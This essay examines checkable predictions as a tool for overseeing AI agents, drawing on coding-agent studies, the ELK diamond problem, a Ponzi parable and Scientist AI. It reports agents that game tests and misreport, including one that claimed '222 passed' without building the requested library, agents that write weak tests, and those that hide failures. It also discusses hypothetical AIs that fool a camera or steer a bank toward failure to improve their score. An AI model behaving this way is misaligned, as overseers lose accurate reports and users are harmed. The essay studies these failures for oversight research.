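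This works only if the opponent knows about the software. Two copies of the same model may both have overlooked it and could then argue for hours about kidneys and infections without mentioning it. The AI's original prediction about last year's records would still fail, even though neither debater could explain why.

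## Software agents: predictions that come true while something is wrong

A prediction can expose an error that two debating AIs have both missed, but only if the error affects what was predicted. This is easy to see in software, because many predictions about a program take only minutes to check. AI agents now plan and carry out programming tasks by themselves, and developers spend more of their time overseeing code they didn't write.

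### A database change with four predictions

Suppose an online shop's order page loads slowly. The shop keeps orders and abandoned shopping baskets in one database table of 3.1 million rows. An agent proposes to delete abandoned baskets more than a year old and to add an index, which lets the database find one customer's rows without reading them all. The shop and its figures are fictional. The agent makes four predictions, which a developer can check on a copy of the database:

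- The deletion will remove between 410,000 and 415,000 rows.
- Of the shop's 640 automated tests, one speed test that now fails will pass, and no other result will change.
- The page will load in under 0.3 seconds instead of 1.8.
- No deleted row will have a payment on record. If even one does, the proposal is mistaken.

| Fault in the proposal | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote the date condition backwards, so recent baskets disappear instead of old ones | 96,000 rows deleted |
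| The database ignores the new index | The page still takes 1.7 seconds |
| Orders paid by bank transfer look like abandoned baskets | 1,900 deleted rows have payments |
| The fraud team compares each month's abandoned baskets with the same month a year earlier | All four predictions come true |

The fraud team's report runs on another department's software, which none of the 640 tests covers. After the deletion, the report will show zero for last year, so every month will look like a surge in fraud. The staff may start ignoring the report.

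Suppose 100 of 1,000 such proposals are faulty, and the predictions would expose 70 of them. A developer who rejects those 70 is left with 30 faulty proposals among 930, or about 3%. But the agent can run the same checks before it submits its proposals. If it repairs the 70 faults, about 3% of the proposals the developer receives are still faulty, but the checks now catch none of them. If it instead changes those 70 proposals just enough to pass the checks, without fixing the faults, all 100 faulty proposals could pass.

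### Perfect scores and missing libraries

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found agents passing tests without delivering what the task asked for. The agents, GitHub Copilot running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. Nobody can click on a library by itself, so the researchers ran their 222 tests of the table's behaviour on a small demonstration app that was supposed to use the library.

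In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't see the test code. One agent never ran them and scored 161. The other eleven scored 221 or 222, but seven of those had written at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration app and left the library's version unused or missing. One agent reported a finished table and "222 passed" at the end of its run, but it had put everything into a single 1,758-line file and built no library.

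The tests were fair, since a correct library would have passed them all, but they measured only part of the request. Ma and colleagues checked whether the passes depended on the library by disabling its code and rerunning the tests. In one run with a perfect score, 12 of the 29 column-resizing tests then failed, as they should have. In another, all 29 still passed, so the library's resizing code was doing nothing. "These tests will fail if you switch off the library" is also a checkable prediction, and a much better one for detecting this fault. The study covers one task and two agents, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

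### Plans, passing tests and visible results

Many developers might not have noticed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. Several judged an agent's work largely by its plan. One said, "I just look at the plan," and did not care what the agent did in between. A plan is a set of predictions about the agent's own actions. A developer could compare it with a record of what the agent did, but these developers mostly assumed that the two matched.

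Several developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, people could treat the code as a "complete black box", although somebody would have to take full responsibility for the tests. Others were stricter; one read and approved every line. But reading doesn't help much without the relevant knowledge. Another developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

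Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, other people's code is slow to read, and each correction may change the code in several places and require another full review. The interviews can't show how many faults the developers missed, and these developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight gets worse the more people do it, because people who keep approving an agent's requests stop reading them closely and lose practice in the skills they need to judge its work. Some agents have also undermined the checks on their work by giving reports that conceal failures.

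An overseer who correctly sees that a result is wrong may still be unable to get it fixed. *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that wrote programs to draw a 3D scene with a house, trees and cars. A person commented on the finished picture without seeing the code. In three groups of ten runs, with instructions ranging from vague to detailed, no picture met all four requirements.

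The clearest failure came from a check meant to stop objects overlapping. The agent's program counted the ground as an object, so it treated every tree as colliding with the ground and ran out of time before placing any. When told that trees were missing, the agent rewrote the check but left out the house, and the trees then overlapped the house. When told about the overlap, it put every object back into the check, including the ground. The comments were accurate, but "the trees are missing" doesn't identify the cause. When the researchers added one instruction to leave the ground out, the agent succeeded within three rounds of feedback in each of three tests. The researchers had supplied the answer, and one person judged all the pictures, so the study is mainly a good illustration.

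An explanation may help a developer who already knows that a run failed and is looking for the cause. The 2026 paper *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* turned the raw logs of failed runs into structured explanations, and reports that they outperformed a language model's general-purpose explanations in a human evaluation. If an explanation of a failure is wrong, a fix based on it will probably not work. Developers have no such test for an explanation of why a proposal is sound.

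### AI critics that point to a line of code

A second AI can also look for faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote a passage of code and state what was wrong with it. To create known faults, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

A specific bug report is a checkable prediction about how a program will fail. One program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", and it enforced this by checking whether a file's path began with those letters. CriticGPT's bug report was that a suitably named folder would get around the check. A developer can test that in a minute by creating a folder called "/safedir2" and asking the program to open a file in it.

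CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a more capable reviewer on all its own code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that it should make a comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If p is the probability that the comment is right, S the cost it would save, V the cost of checking it and F the harm of a false alarm, the comment is worthwhile when

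pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, or p > (V + F)/(S + F).

Suppose, with invented figures, that missing a real bug would waste two hours, and that a false alarm does ten minutes' worth of damage on top of the time spent checking it. If a developer needs 20 minutes to check a comment, it should be at least 23% likely to be right to be worth checking. If the comment comes with a test that takes two minutes, 9% is enough. A critic can therefore usefully raise many more doubts if its claims are easy to check.

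Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments, but *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that they adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of other people's. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved. These studies measure different things, and OpenAI trained its reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs. Developers can also ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

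*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a more serious result from a controlled study. AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time. Newer agents are good at finding faults in small programs. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026), three agents located 98.2% to 99.9% of 610 planted faults just by reading the code, although every program was short, had a precise specification and contained a fault.

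A critic would find no faulty line in the shop's deletion code, because the code works as intended and the harm appears in another program that the critic may never see. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught more critical problems when it could search and run the whole codebase, so wider access might help a critic find the fraud report. They also warn that teams could come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

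### The camera and the missing diamond

A developer could still discover the fraud report by asking the right colleague. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a harder problem, in which everything people can observe looks right. Its example is a diamond in a guarded room.

An AI predicts what the room's camera will show after any given sequence of actions. A planning program then picks the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some actions keep thieves out. Others let a thief take the diamond but fool the camera into showing it still in place. The AI predicts the video correctly in both cases, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the diamond is safe. The planning program may even choose to fool the camera if that is an easier way to produce the right video.

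To predict what a fooled camera will show, the AI needs some internal representation of what is fooling the camera. People would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is there, but training could produce either of two ways of answering. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's own model of the world contains, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happened | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
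|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief took it and fooled the camera | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Trainers can reward correct answers only where they know the truth, and in those cases an AI that reports the truth gives the same answer as a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe. If the camera fools the trainers, they will reward the human simulator for being wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even if trainers avoided all such mistakes, the AI would still have no reason to prefer the truth over what its questioner believes. Adding a scale under the diamond would help only if the thief couldn't fool the scale as well.

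The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One proposal imagined a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. A direct translator would describe the last two attempts in almost the same way, while a human simulator would suddenly switch from "it's gone" to "it's there", so training could penalise sudden changes. But the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect, and honest answers could then change just as suddenly. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample of this sort for every main family of proposals.

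ARC was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training based on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to make it honest, even if the feedback is perfect. Training might still produce honest systems most of the time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites some encouraging studies, in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were right and researchers found patterns inside models that track whether a statement is true.

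### A fraud that keeps its promises

Predictions can also keep coming true for years before the failure happens. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated points out that its investors have always received 144% of their money after two years. He complains that sceptics offer only theories. Another character, the Epistemologist, replies that the payouts fit two theories equally well. The company may be earning 20% a year, or it may be paying earlier investors with later investors' money.

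This can last for years. Suppose everyone invests the same amount and withdraws after two years, and the company earns nothing. Each group of investors must then be 1.44 times as large as the one before. If the first has 100 people, the company can pay ten groups in full over 20 years, provided that the eleventh has about 3,830 people. If it then fails to recruit a twelfth, the eleventh group, which is 31% of everyone who ever invested, loses everything, even though all ten earlier predictions were correct. The sceptic's theory implies that the company will collapse, but not when. A track record is weak evidence against a failure that is rare or still to come.

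The parable is awkward for anyone who prefers checkable predictions, because the fraudulent company makes the clearest one. Yudkowsky's Epistemologist compares the company's prediction to claiming that a coin always lands heads. One toss of a fair coin has a 50% chance of refuting that claim and no chance of refuting the claim that the coin is fair, but this is no reason to believe the coin is biased. An investor would learn more from checking something that would differ if the company were a fraud, such as whether its accounts hold enough to repay everyone today.

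### Predictions that cause their own success

The spokesperson's forecast also helps make itself true, since each person who believes it brings in money for the next payout. A widely believed forecast of collapse would stop the money and cause the collapse. Participants in Naito and Shirado's study changed their choices in response to an AI's predictions, and here people across a whole market do the same.

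An AI that optimizes only for its score could do harm this way. Suppose it forecasts whether a weak bank will fail. If it announces a 30% chance, most customers stay and the true chance is 30%. If it announces 95%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the second a better one, 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. Training on the results would therefore reward the AI for making the bank more likely to fail.

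An AI can also improve its record by choosing easy predictions. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined the tests that coding agents add to their own work. A strong check compares the program's output with what it should be, while a weak one may confirm little more than that the program runs. Depending on the agent, 18% to 67% of new test files contained strong checks. A developer who saw only that every test had passed could not tell whether the checks were strong or weak.

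Reporting only the best of many trials misleads in the same way as showing only the most convincing of many arguments. If the shop's page loads in under 0.3 seconds only 10% of the time, an agent that loads it 20 times has an 88% chance of meeting the target at least once.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. An outsider often can't tell whether a reported result was the only attempt or the best of many. A developer can prevent this by recording the predictions before any trial and logging every trial.

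### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

The bank forecast raises a wider dispute about training in an extreme form. Outcome supervision rewards an AI for results, such as tests that pass or a video that shows the diamond. Process supervision rewards it for steps that a person judges sensible, whatever the result. An AI rewarded for its steps gains nothing by fooling the camera, as long as the person recognises the step that would fool it.

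Supporters of outcome supervision can reply that people are poor judges of steps. They may reject a good step they don't understand or approve a bad one that sounds convincing. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters held accountable for their reasoning were more persuasive but less accurate than those held accountable for results. An AI's account of its steps may also be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that roughly 10% of the time, an agent was wrong about why it had done something, and that it sounded very confident in those cases.

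The safety of rewarding results depends largely on how fully the final check covers what people want. Ding and colleagues give mathematical proof as the purest case of a reliable check, because software can verify every step and a proof that passes is correct. The 222 tests of the data table didn't check whether the library did anything, so rewarding results is much safer for the proof than for the table. In the shop's case, someone reviewing the steps of the deletion might have asked which other programs read the old baskets, which the four predictions didn't cover.

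### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind LawZero's Scientist AI and proposes never rewarding an AI for the effects of its answers. Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. It learns from a fixed set of data, and no part of its training depends on what happens after someone uses its predictions. Training would therefore not reward it for announcing 95% for the bank. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, separate software chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

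The training data also separate facts from claims. If a guard writes that the diamond is safe, the data record that the guard wrote it. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. The Predictor must then treat "the diamond is safe" as one possible explanation of what the guard wrote. People could later ask for the probability that the diamond is safe, instead of the probability that a guard would say so. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to favor facts as explanations because a single fact can account for many people's statements, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing.

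The approach might fail in the diamond example. If the camera has fooled every guard, "they all believe the diamond is there" explains their reports as well as "the diamond is there", so the Predictor needs other evidence to tell the two explanations apart. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem, because an AI could have knowledge that it never puts into words.

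Their main safety result concerns a Predictor that would cause serious harm by repeatedly understating danger. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward. But nobody has measured either number for a real system. The guarantee also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, dangers that can't be inferred from the data, or deliberate misuse.

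Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the design would be so sound in practice or will arrive before other companies' systems make it irrelevant. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale version would cost billions. Wiblin also asked why the leading companies weren't investing in the idea if it could make AI more capable, as Bengio believes. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their existing methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

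Bengio's nearer-term plan is to use the Predictor as a guardrail that estimates the risk of another AI's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Before the shop deleted anything, its developer could ask for the probability that somebody still relies on the old baskets. None of the 640 tests could check a prediction of 30%, but the developer could check it by asking the other departments.
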